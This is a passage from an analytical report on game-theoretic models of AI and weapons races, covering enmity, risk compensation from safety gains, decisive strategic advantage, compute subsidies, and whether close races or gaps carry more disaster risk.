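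### From the tie back to the gap

With the tie solved, we can go back one step to the state where the leader has reached level 2 and the laggard is still at level 1. If neither implements in a given period, the leader masters the technology and wins with probability 0.25. The probability that the leader fails to master it and the laggard catches up is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. In the remaining cases nothing changes. If both keep waiting, the leader therefore masters the technology before the laggard catches up in four races out of seven.

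Assume that both rivals would implement partially in a tie, so that a tie is worth −0.224 to each. Waiting in the gap is then worth 3/7 × (−0.224) = −0.096 to the leader. A partial attempt is worth −0.098, so the leader narrowly prefers to wait. The laggard also waits, because waiting is worth −0.268 to it and an attempt −0.384, as its only version carries a 25% chance of disaster. Stafford and colleagues find the same equilibrium for this part of their chart and write it as (0, 0, 1), listing the versions that a rival implements when it leads, lags or is tied. Starting from the gap, the overall disaster risk is three-sevenths of the 8.7% risk in a tie, or 3.7%, but at higher enmity the gap can be more dangerous than a tie.

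Whether the leader waits depends on what it expects to happen if the laggard catches up. If it expected both sides to implement fully in the resulting tie, the tie would be worth −0.373 to it and waiting in the gap −0.160. A single partial attempt against a waiting laggard would give it −0.130, so it would no longer wait. Expecting the bad equilibrium in the tie therefore makes the leader less careful while it is still ahead, even though its technology is no more dangerous than before.

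### Is defeat always better than disaster?

The model requires e to be below 1, which Stafford and colleagues call an important limit on its scope. They illustrate the requirement with two leaders who would each rather see the other rule the world than see both countries annihilated. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite preference. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who use the slogan to warn that officials who find defeat unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

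Taken literally, the slogan puts e above 1, but the model can represent officials who run the terrible risks in the warning without supposing that they would rather die than lose. For example, a state that is certain to lose if it does nothing, and certain to win if its gamble avoids disaster, will accept a 10% chance of disaster if e exceeds 0.1.

Some governments might nevertheless value defeat at −1 or worse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that foreign governments might accept a risk of nuclear war if they fear that the winner would otherwise use its advantage to destroy their countries. A ruler who expects to be killed after a defeat may also see little difference between defeat and a disaster for everyone, whatever the population thinks. However, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) observes that human extinction may be substantially worse than an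 adversary's victory, which would make e small.

If e did exceed 1, the solution would change qualitatively. A laggard facing certain defeat would prefer a disaster, so its threat to cause one if the leader won would become credible. Safety measures that protect a rival from its own recklessness would also be of little use against a rival that wanted a disaster.

### Free learning at a fixed speed

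As with the lone actor, the rivals' patience depends on delay carrying no penalty, and so does the finding that mild enmity leads to no risk at all. Let e be 0.15, which is low enough for both rivals to wait when tied, and suppose that each period without a result lowers each rival's payoff by a small amount k. With a learning chance of 0.25, someone reaches mastery after 2.3 periods on average, and both rivals keep waiting only if k is below about 0.011. With a learning chance of 0.01, as in another of the paper's charts, the average wait is 50 periods and k must be below 0.0005. Slow learning can therefore drive the rivals to gamble, but only if delay carries some penalty.

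Stafford and colleagues discuss one such cost, the effort of competing. A state might implement a dangerous technology because it could no longer afford the race, but they expect this to be rare. Governments cannot easily turn large shares of national resources into faster research, and historical cases in which spending on research alone became unsustainable are hard to find. Producing weapons and maintaining armies has strained societies far more often. Their argument covers money but not other pressures against delay, such as a leader's fear of losing office before the technology is ready.

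A laggard loses nothing by staying in the race, so it never drops out. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower in a patent race quits if it has no hope of becoming the favourite, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. In the implementation game, a discouraged laggard holds off implementing but keeps learning, so the leader can never be sure that its rival is no longer a threat.

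The fixed learning chance is also the same for the leader and the laggard, so a lead neither helps the leader pull further ahead nor helps the laggard catch up by imitation. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models both effects. It follows the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their computing hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use generates learning, and the profits pay for more hardware, while the spread of knowledge helps the follower catch up. Across thousands of simulations with different parameter values, either the follower catches up or the feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance.

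In the implementation game, if both sides have a 0.25 chance of learning, the leader has a 57% chance of reaching mastery before the laggard catches up. This figure rises to 80% if feedback doubles the leader's chance of learning to 0.5, and falls to 40% if imitation doubles the laggard's instead. Either change alters the value of waiting for both sides, so it can change who gambles.

The game also assumes that learning eventually makes implementation perfectly safe. This gives the rivals a reason to wait, but the assumption may not hold for every technology. Stafford and colleagues tried a version in which full implementation at level 3 is as risky as at the other levels, though more likely to succeed, and report largely similar results.

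### One win ends the race

In the game, a single successful implementation permanently settles the rivalry. Patent-race models often share this feature, since a patent goes to one firm. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, study two players racing for an indivisible prize that goes to whoever finishes first. They find that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival. In the implementation game, however, a rival makes a large difference. Either player would wait for mastery if it were alone, but it gambles on a technology it hasn't mastered when it faces a rival at the same level and enmity is 0.3.

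*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models a race with no finishing line, in which two firms innovate repeatedly. The state is the number of innovations by which one firm leads the other, and it changes randomly, with probabilities that depend on each firm's effort. A firm invests heavily when it is far enough ahead, to secure a lasting lead, and when it is behind, to regain the lead or at least keep the rival from pulling away. Competition is therefore not always fiercest when the firms are level.

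In Hörner's race, the leader wins because the laggard stops trying, and the lead needed for that is a result of the game. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that such a race would be quite different from theirs. They expect effort and corner-cutting to peak around the point where the laggard is about to give up, because a little extra speed is most valuable there. This is a conjecture, since neither model combines a perpetual race with a shared disaster.

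### Can a decisive strategic advantage be won and kept?

The kind of race that best describes advanced AI depends on whether a lead in AI could become decisive and stay decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a position whose holder can get its way across all levers of power and "sustain that position indefinitely". This definition, like Bostrom's, is stronger than the implementation game needs, but the game also requires that the loser can't come back.

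Some argue that a lead in AI could be decisive because AI systems may speed up AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". A few months might separate systems at roughly human level from far more capable ones. The leader could then build weapons against which even nuclear deterrence would not protect the other side. Rendall and colleagues list some of the feared capabilities, including AI that can find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, and an impenetrable missile defence.

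They also report a reply from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Other analysts expect espionage to erase any advantage soon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the most detailed case against a decisive lead, and three of their points bear directly on the model.

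There may be no single decisive step in capability. AI at level 30 might defeat AI at level 15 but not AI at level 29. In that case, the leader has to be far ahead, not just first to a particular level. The implementation game has only three levels, though, and whoever reaches the top one first, even by a single period, wins everything.

The laggard can also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would protect a company against the best-resourced state attackers. In 2025, when they wrote, AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. A state that stole a finished model, and had the skill to use it, could erase most of a lead at once. It could also sabotage the leader's data centres or strike them with missiles. The implementation game allows neither theft nor attack. A player's knowledge never falls,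 and its rival cannot speed up or slow down its growth.

Their third point is that the very fast progress of an intelligence explosion makes it harder for a state to keep control of its AI, and a state has an advantage only if it controls its AI. Even a large technical lead might therefore not give any country a decisive advantage. They don't consider any of these points conclusive, because AI might improve cyber defence as well as attack, and nobody knows how far states would go to stop a rival.

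The record so far gives the sceptics some support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, without gaining a lasting lead in capability. A Lowy Institute writer expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones build a superintelligence, points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and sees no race "with a clear end point". This evidence is limited because it comes from a period in which AI had not yet taken over AI research, and Aschenbrenner argues that leads will behave differently once it has. Sytsma's simulations don't resolve the matter either, because they show that both outcomes are possible and the strength of the feedback still has to be measured.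 They also concern economic dominance, and assume that AI can replace human labour perfectly and stays under control.

Whether mutual waiting is an equilibrium can depend on how likely a win is to last. Suppose that a win lasts only with some probability, and that otherwise the loser recovers and the rivals return to an even footing, worth −e/2 to each. In the tie with an enmity of 0.3 and δ0 at 0.25, mutual waiting is not an equilibrium when every win is final, but it is one if a win has less than about a 63% chance of lasting. Making a win less durable has much the same effect as lowering enmity, because there is less to gain by going first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the same step with invented payoffs. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Because of their doubts about a decisive advantage, they lower the payoff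 for racing alone to 3, so racing no longer beats restraint against a restrained rival.

Leaders act on how long they expect an advantage to last, which may differ from how long it would actually last. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and warn that fears of a disarming first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis even if the fears were unfounded. Two governments that both believe the winner will gain a decisive advantage will play the game as if that were true, and can cause a disaster even if it is false.

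*The Manhattan Trap* assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligent AI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and concludes that racing would still be self-defeating. Such an advantage would require extremely rapid growth in capability, which is also when losing control is most likely. If this is right, the value of victory and the chance of disaster rise together. In the implementation game they are separate parameters, so one can raise the first while holding the second fixed. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the situation as a trust dilemma, which has the structure of the stag hunt, and proposes a system for verifying that nobody is building the technology in secret.

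## Can making the technology safer raise the chance of disaster?

In the implementation game, making the technology safer can make the race more likely to end in disaster. Safer here means a lower full implementation risk, δ0, which is the probability that a rival causes a disaster when it tries the most capable version its knowledge allows. If the rivals behave as before, lowering δ0 reduces the overall risk of disaster. But it also makes trying the most capable version more attractive, so rivals who had been waiting, or using a weaker version that they understand better, may switch to it. Economists call this change in behaviour risk compensation.

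Risk compensation differs from moral hazard, as Stafford and colleagues point out. A driver who speeds up because the car has better brakes is compensating for a lower risk of an accident. Speeding up because an insurer will pay for the damage is moral hazard, since an accident is no less likely but somebody else bears the cost. In the game, each rival still loses 1 in a disaster and cannot pass that loss on. The rivals take more chances only because each attempt is less likely to cause a disaster.

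### How the risk changes in the race with a gap

Stafford and colleagues show the effect in two charts, for races that start with the leader at knowledge level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Each chart plots the lowest overall disaster risk across all equilibria against the full implementation risk. Enmity is 0.3 in one chart and 0.6 in the other, and all other values are the same as in the earlier tie example.

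At an enmity of 0.3, both rivals implement fully at every stage if the full implementation risk is below about 17%. Above that, an equilibrium appears in which the laggard waits because the only version it can build is too dangerous. The leader then implements partially, and the rivals implement fully only if the laggard catches up. At about 20%, a still safer equilibrium appears, in which both wait while there is a gap and implement partially in a tie. The leader stops implementing partially while ahead because it now has less to fear from a tie.

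At an enmity of 0.6, the chart's peak is higher and further to the right. Losing is worse for the rivals, so the danger must be greater before they hold back, and the leader never stops making partial attempts. The paper doesn't state the exact heights of the lines, so the table gives this report's own calculations from the model's rules. These put the second change at an enmity of 0.3 closer to 21% than 20%.

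| What the rivals do | Enmity 0.3: full implementation risk | Enmity 0.3: overall disaster risk | Enmity 0.6: full implementation risk | Enmity 0.6: overall disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always implement fully | below 17% | 5% to 18% | below 31% | 5% to 33% |
| Implement fully only in a tie | 17% to 21% | 9% to 10% | 31% to 34% | 11% to 12% |
| Never implement fully | above 21% | 3.7% | above 34% | 8.1% |

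Stafford and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that the same pattern can occur when the rivals are tied at level 2, provided that partial attempts carry a low enough risk of disaster and the weaker version works neither too rarely nor too often. Below a threshold value of the full implementation risk, δ0, the lowest overall disaster risk rises steadily with δ0. At the threshold, this overall risk drops and then stays constant, because the rivals no longer use the version that δ0 describes. They prove this only for the tie and use computations over many parameter values for the gap. They report that the proposition also holds with more than two rivals, and when a disaster harms only the side that causes it.

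### The threshold in a tie

We can calculate the threshold for the earlier example, again using our own arithmetic. If both rivals implement partially in every period, the overall disaster risk is 8.7%, as before, and each rival's expected payoff is −0.087 − 0.456e, where e is enmity.

Now let one rival switch to full implementation for a single period. Its more capable version goes first. It loses 1 with probability δ0, and with probability 0.05 its attempt fails harmlessly and the race continues with the other side's partial attempt, which is worth −0.075 − 0.688e to the rival that switched. Otherwise it wins and gets 0. Its expected payoff is therefore −δ0 − 0.004 − 0.034e. Partial implementation is an equilibrium only if switching does not pay, which requires

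δ0 ≥ 0.084 + 0.422e.

With an enmity of 0.3, this gives the 21% threshold mentioned earlier. Suppose researchers cut the risk of full implementation from 22% to 20%. Partial implementation is then no longer an equilibrium. Mutual waiting isn't one either, because in this example it requires an enmity of at most 0.2. Both rivals implement fully, and the overall disaster risk rises from 8.7% to 21.0%. Each rival's expected payoff falls from −0.22 to −0.33, but neither can gain by returning to partial implementation on its own.

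| Full implementation risk | Overall disaster risk in the least risky equilibrium | Overall disaster risk if both implement fully |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.7% | 26.3% |
| 22% | 8.7% | 23.1% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 15% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 8% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Once both rivals implement fully, further safety gains reduce the chance of disaster. But the full implementation risk has to fall below about 8.3%, a cut of more than three-fifths, before the race is as safe as it was at 22%.

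### When safety gains help

A safety gain always helps if the rivals are already using their most dangerous version, and high enmity makes them more likely to do so. With a full implementation risk of 25%, partial implementation is possible when the rivals are tied only if enmity is below about 0.39. Above that, they implement fully, and each cut in the risk of an attempt makes the race safer. If enmity is above about 0.99, partial implementation is not an equilibrium for any value of δ0 that the model permits, so the paradox cannot occur in a tie.

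Large gains can also help when the rivals have been holding back, as the 8.3% line shows. But the lower the enmity, the harder it is for a safety gain to bring the disaster risk below its level under restraint. At an enmity of 0.15, two tied rivals can wait for mastery with no risk if the full implementation risk is at least about 7.1%. If safety research reduces the full implementation risk from 8% to 7%, waiting is no longer an equilibrium, both rivals implement fully, and the overall disaster risk rises from zero to 7.4%. The overall risk would return to zero only if the technology were perfectly safe.

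Stafford and colleagues nevertheless find that lowering enmity never raises the lowest overall disaster risk, whatever the other parameters. In the tie with a full implementation risk of 20%, reducing enmity from 0.3 to 0.2 makes mutual waiting possible and cuts the lowest overall disaster risk from 21% to zero, a larger reduction than any safety gain in the example achieves.

### Should researchers share their safety results?

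In 2022, Stafford and colleagues observed that the major military powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons. Governments feared that such weapons might kill civilians or escalate a crisis by mistake. Partial progress on safety could persuade them that the weapons were safe enough to field, even if much of the danger remained. Stafford and colleagues therefore advise researchers to consider holding back small safety improvements until they have a substantial one. They do not advise against safety research, and they note that sharing results reduces the danger when hostile states would deploy their most powerful weapons anyway.

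This advice depends heavily on choosing the least risky equilibrium. At an enmity of 0.3, it is also always an equilibrium for tied rivals to implement fully. If they are already doing so, each safety gain makes the race safer (see the last column of the table), and withholding one does harm.

A researcher who doesn't know which equilibrium the rivals are in can still compare the effects of sharing in each. If the rivals are implementing partially, sharing the improvement from 22% to 20% raises the overall disaster risk by 12.3 percentage points. If they are implementing fully, sharing lowers it by only 2.1 points. Sharing therefore reduces the expected risk only if the rivals are at least 85% likely to be implementing fully already. Sharing an improvement from 22% to 10% adds only 1.8 points in the first case and removes 12.6 in the second, so a 12% likelihood is enough. In this example,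 the objection defeats the case for withholding a large improvement but not a small one. The researcher can also partly observe what the rivals are doing now, since a state that has fielded a dangerous weapon is not holding back.

Researchers could instead make the weaker version safer, which Stafford and colleagues suggest as a way to draw states away from the riskier one. With an enmity of 0.3 and a full implementation risk of 20%, reducing the risk of a partial attempt from 5% to 2% makes partial implementation an equilibrium again, and the lowest overall disaster risk falls from 21% to 3.5%. At an enmity of 0.15, however, the same improvement raises that risk from zero to 3.5%, because rivals that could previously have waited are now tempted by the safer partial attempt. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Trager, likewise conclude that the risks and benefits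 of cooperating on AI safety depend on the area of cooperation.

### Does the reversal depend on having only a few versions?

The sudden jumps in the charts occur because a rival can choose among only two or three actions. If developers could adjust capability in small steps, they would respond to a small safety gain with a small increase in capability. Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two colleagues also built a model with such a continuous choice, described in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In that model, competition can still cancel out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. A breakthrough can also raise the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions about how the winner is determined and how the breakthrough scales with performance. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, considers this case "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

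In the continuous model, safety gains work best when developers have reached a performance boundary, where further capability is prohibitively difficult to achieve. These developers keep the extra safety because they cannot turn it into speed. Careless developers are more likely to be at this boundary, which agrees with the finding that safety research helps most when rivals are already reckless.

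Even without a rival, a lab can respond to safety work by increasing capability so much that the chance of disaster rises. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the EA Forum, models a single AI lab that chooses a capability level C after others have done an amount S of safety work. In the simplest version, the probability of survival is exp(−C/S) and the lab's payoff if it survives is C + k, where k is the value of life without AI compared with catastrophe. The lab maximizes the product of the two by choosing C = S − k when that is positive. If k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and the chance of catastrophe is 39%. If safety work doubles to S = 4, the lab chooses C = 3 and the chance rises to 53%.

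This result assumes that capability can grow without limit. If C cannot exceed 3, doubling the safety work again to S = 8 does not change the lab's behaviour, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 31%. The post's author notes that aviation has followed a similar path. If aeroplanes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, few people would have died in them, because hardly anyone would have flown. Once people flew widely, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight.

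*The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (Hoy and Polborn, 2014) analyzes a more general game in which each player's payoff depends on its own precautions and the average precautions of the others. It derives conditions under which better safety technology leaves the players worse off. If the technology is mandatory, the outcome depends partly on whether the players' actions help or harm each other.

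### Cheaper computing power

Help other than safety research can also change how much risk developers take. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance, which raises their own chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. When computing power becomes cheaper, developers can afford more of both.

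Three numbers determine whether cheaper computing power makes identical developers safer. A 1% increase in the computing power used for safety raises the odds of avoiding disaster by α%, a 1% increase in the computing power used for performance raises performance by β%, and a 1% increase in performance lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by θ%. Disaster becomes more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

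For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 4 to 1. If the developer doubles both kinds of spending and θ is 1.5, the odds fall to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. If θ is 0.5, they rise to about 4.8 to 1, or 83%. This example shows the reason for the rule but does not solve the game, because developers need not expand both kinds of spending equally. Jensen and colleagues solved the game by computer and tested their claims at many combinations of parameters, but did not prove them.

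A subsidy to one developer can also raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on its size. Unless θ is low, a small subsidy makes disaster more likely, because the developer uses it to compete harder. With a large enough subsidy, the others can hardly compete, so the favoured developer can spend freely on safety and the chance of disaster approaches zero. This depends on the prize being fixed, since a developer that valued performance for its own sake might keep pushing ahead even without rivals.

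Subsidizing the more cautious developer is not always best. If caution means believing that safety is expensive, helping that developer is reliably better only when its rival is far more optimistic and only the winner can cause a disaster. If caution means fearing disaster more, it is often better to help the less fearful developer. That developer is under less pressure when it leads, and the cautious one will not cut its own safety much to catch up.

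Safety requirements can reduce risk, though perhaps not by much, without slowing the race. Gan considers a rule that makes each of three racing labs devote 25% of its computing power to safety, compared with 5% in his main scenario. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, while a common limit on research would reduce it to 4%.

### Evidence from roads and racetracks

The best-known evidence for risk compensation comes from driving. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman found that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* reports that many later studies of driving and other fields found little or no compensation, and suggests that it is usually only partial. Some compensation may be hard to detect because drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits.

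The evidence that drivers take more risks when their cars are safer seems especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Going slightly faster can give a racing driver a much better chance of winning, whereas it saves an ordinary driver only a few minutes. Rivals in a technology race also have much to gain from a little more speed, so they may compensate for added safety more than studies of ordinary traffic suggest. But the comparison doesn't show that they would compensate enough to make disaster more likely. NASCAR drivers can also respond to the same danger many times, while the rivals in the models may face only one disaster.

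Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may already be an example. It makes AI systems more reliable, and the post's author suggests that this may have made some labs willing to release more capable ones. A commenter objected that labs were showing little restraint for the sake of safety, so making systems safer could not reduce it much. The author largely agreed about the present but thought this could change as systems became more dangerous. The commenter also pointed out that technical safety work helps developers agree on how large the risks are. In a race, this could keep the most optimistic developer from pressing ahead while the others hold back.

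## Is a close race more dangerous than one with a clear leader?

There are two plausible views about when a race is most dangerous. One is that rivals neglect safety most when they are level, because a small gain then decides who wins. In the Armstrong model, for example, the leader gives up more safety when the second team is close behind. The other view is that the danger comes from a laggard that can't win by being careful and also understands the technology least.

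Stafford and colleagues find that either view can be right, and compare the rivals to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cheat if they are likely to be caught, and runners who are far behind give up. A runner who is a little behind may be able to win only by cheating. In the implementation game, cheating means using a technology before understanding it.

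### Three cases

Proposition 2 compares the lowest overall disaster risk in a tie, where both rivals are at knowledge level 2, with the lowest risk in a gap, where the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The comparison depends on the product e(1 − σ1). Here e is enmity and σ1 is the chance that version 1, the weaker version, fails harmlessly. The chance that an attempt with version 1 settles the race, by victory or disaster, is therefore 1 − σ1, which Stafford and colleagues call low-tech performance. With δ1 for the disaster risk of a partial attempt and τ for a threshold above 2δ1, the three cases are:

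- If e(1 − σ1) is at most 2δ1, neither a gap nor a tie carries any risk, because the rivals wait for mastery.
- If e(1 − σ1) is above 2δ1 but no higher than τ, the tie is riskier. The laggard waits while it is behind, and both rivals implement partially if it catches up.
- If e(1 − σ1) is above τ, the gap is riskier. The laggard implements while it is behind, with the full implementation risk δ0, but would use a safer version of equal capability if it caught up.

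The proposition holds when the partial implementation risk is low, the full implementation risk is intermediate, and learning is either slow enough or fast enough. These conditions are not necessary, and computations show the same pattern for many other parameter values.

Enmity and low-tech performance appear as a product because an attempt settles the race with probability 1 − σ1, which spares the laggard an expected loss roughly proportional to the enmity e. The attempt also carries a probability δ0 of losing 1. The more a laggard hates its rival, therefore, the less effective a technology it will gamble on. But it won't gamble if losing hardly matters to it, however good the technology, or if the technology almost never works, however strong the enmity.

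### The chart with numbers

Stafford and colleagues illustrate the three cases in a chart with low-tech performance on the horizontal axis and enmity on the vertical axis. They set the full implementation risk at 0.11, the partial implementation risk at 0.01, the probability that the stronger version fails harmlessly at 0.75, and each rival's chance of learning at 0.01 per period. The region without risk is at the bottom, the region where the tie is riskier is above it, and the region where the gap is riskier is in the upper right. A downward-sloping curve separates the last two.

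The chart shows which state is riskier but not by how much. With these values, the model's restrictions keep low-tech performance between 11% and 15%. Solving the game at 14% gives these risks:

| Enmity | Leader in the gap | Laggard in the gap | Both rivals in a tie | Disaster risk from the gap | Disaster risk from the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | waits | waits | wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | waits | waits | implement partially | 3.4% | 6.8% |
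| 0.50 | implements partially | waits | implement partially | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | implements partially | implements | implement partially | 41% | 6.8% |

When the laggard gambles, the gap is about six times as dangerous as the tie. When the tie is riskier, the difference is at most a few percentage points, and it is negligible over most of that region, because learning here is so slow that the leader's partial attempts usually settle the race before the laggard could catch up. The difference in this middle region is larger when learning is faster. In the earlier example with a learning chance of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.3, the risk was 3.7% from the gap and 8.7% from the tie.

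At an enmity of 0.9, the gamble is worthwhile for the laggard even though its attempt has a 3% chance of success and an 11% chance of disaster. If the race goes on, the laggard expects to lose about 0.84. Success would avoid that entire loss, and a disaster would add only 0.16 to it. The expected gain from the attempt is 0.03 × 0.84, or about 0.025, and the expected loss is 0.11 × 0.16, or about 0.018.

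### Why the leader may act early

With the chart's values, the laggard gambles only if enmity is above about 0.74, but moderate enmity is enough if the technology is more likely to work. Suppose the weaker version fails harmlessly half the time and the stronger version 39% of the time, with everything else as in the chart. The laggard's attempt then has a 39% chance of success and still has an 11% chance of disaster, and the laggard gambles at an enmity of 0.4.

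The leader then has to decide how to respond. By implementing fully, it can be sure of going first, but its own chance of causing a disaster rises from 1% to 11%. The table shows what happens if the rivals follow each pattern for as long as the gap lasts, and implement partially if the laggard catches up:

| What the rivals do | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Overall disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
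| Leader implements partially, laggard waits | −0.022 | −0.410 | 2.0% |
| Leader implements partially, laggard implements | −0.275 | −0.316 | 11.9% |
| Leader implements fully, laggard implements | −0.265 | −0.438 | 18.9% |
| Tied, both implement partially | −0.216 | −0.216 | 2.0% |

Only the third row is an equilibrium in the gap. The laggard would deviate from the first row because it does better by gambling, and the leader would deviate from the second because it does slightly better by going first. The leader's response raises the risk of disaster by seven percentage points and leaves the laggard worse off than if it were certain to be defeated, in which case it would lose 0.4. The laggard still can't do better by waiting, because the leader would keep making full attempts.

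The leader acts early partly to avoid defeat and partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this example the second reason is decisive, because the leader would keep to partial attempts if a disaster caused by the laggard did not harm the leader. Stafford and colleagues compare this pressure to act early to preventive attacks, in which a state strikes because it expects to be in a worse position if it waits.

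The leader's payoff would also rise, from −0.265 to −0.216, if the laggard caught up. Both rivals would do better than in the gap equilibrium if the laggard could credibly promise to wait, so they have room to bargain.

### How far the result extends

Proposition 2 still holds in the version where a disaster harms only the side that causes it, so it doesn't depend on the leader's wish to prevent the laggard's disaster. The laggard's recklessness is enough to produce the result, and the leader's response strengthens it.

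The version of the model without a perfectly safe level of knowledge allows a comparison between a tie, a small gap and a large gap. A large gap is the most dangerous when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, and the safest when either is low.

With three racers, Stafford and colleagues can also vary the number of leaders. One leader with two laggards is safest when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either of these.

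A tie can also be safer than a gap even when neither rival holds back. If both kinds of attempt carry little risk, the rivals may implement fully throughout the race. The tie is still safer if enmity and low-tech performance are high enough, because once the laggard has caught up, somebody is more likely to win or master the technology before a disaster occurs. If partial attempts are dangerous enough, tied rivals instead wait for mastery. The tie then carries no risk, so a gap cannot be safer.

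The model has only a few knowledge levels, so it can't show exactly how close the rivals must be before the laggard becomes careful. Stafford and colleagues don't think an exact tie is necessary, and suggest that rivals may become more cautious as the gap shrinks.

### What other races suggest about laggards

Classic economic models of research races support the view that close races are the most intense. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap shrinks. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached the same conclusion for a two-stage race.

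The earlier patent example helps explain why. When the leader needs one more breakthrough and the laggard needs two, the next breakthrough by either firm raises its chance of winning by 25 percentage points, from 75% to 100% for the leader or from 25% to 50% for the laggard. When both need only one, a breakthrough raises a firm's chance from 50% to 100%, so the firms have more reason to work hard when they are tied. When one firm is ahead, it has more reason to work hard than the laggard, because its next breakthrough wins the prize, while the laggard's only ties the race and leads to another expensive contest.

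Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, shows that this result depends on how research works. In his model, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends on its current spending and on the knowledge built up from its past spending. A firm with a large stock of knowledge can spend less, because that knowledge may produce the discovery anyway. The follower therefore usually spends more than the leader, and for a given total of knowledge, competition is fiercest when the firms are unequal. But if each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last, the follower spends less than the leader at first, and more only after it has built up enough knowledge of its own.

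One of Doraszelski's examples is the race to sequence the human genome. After Celera Genomics entered as the underdog in 1998, the publicly funded Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up its work. By his account, Celera still finished a draft first, in 2000. The example supports his claim that falling behind doesn't necessarily discourage a competitor, although one race can't show how often this happens.

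These models measure effort, which isn't the same as danger. Models in which competitors choose how much risk to take are closer to the implementation game. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one, because the laggard has nothing to lose. Researchers have also tested this idea on human players. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) finds that patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both take risks while neither is far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant.

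Taking risks doesn't necessarily help the laggard catch up. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, the laggard chooses a less promising line of research because it differs from the leader's. If both followed the same line, they would tend to succeed or fail together and the gap would remain. The worse line gives the laggard a chance to get ahead, but on average the leader's advantage grows.

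*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a contest between two players who can gamble or quit. Both pay a running cost to stay in, and at any moment only the one in front can win. Each can advance steadily or make a risky move with an unpredictable result. A follower that is too far behind quits. Otherwise it always takes the risky move, however poor the average return, because the gap would never close if both players advanced steadily. The leader avoids the risky move if it is not worthwhile on average. If its average return is somewhat better than that of steady progress, the leader also takes it when the follower is close to quitting, to drive the follower out.

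### When the gamble can harm everyone

In these research races, a failed gamble mainly harms the player that took it. When a risky move by the follower in Liu's model fails, the leader ends up further ahead. But in the implementation game, the laggard's gamble can also destroy the leader. In the example with an enmity of 0.4, the leader loses 0.022 on average if the laggard waits, but 0.265 in the equilibrium where the laggard gambles.

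A shared disaster also gives the laggard a reason for restraint that it lacks in a research race. A firm that is about to lose a patent is no worse off if its long shot fails, whereas a state that causes a disaster loses 1 − e more than it would by accepting defeat. This difference is large when enmity (e) is low but disappears as e approaches 1, which leaves the laggard in a position like that of the desperate competitor in Cabral's race. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, but that Russia might.

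The goals of policy differ too. The organizer of Liu's contest wants success as soon as possible, so wants the follower to stay in and keep gambling. If the prize money is too small to keep both players in indefinitely, giving all of it to the winner is the best way to keep the follower gambling. If a gamble could harm everyone, the organizer would have reason to give the loser a share instead, which has the same effect as lowering enmity.

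### Should outsiders narrow or widen the gap?

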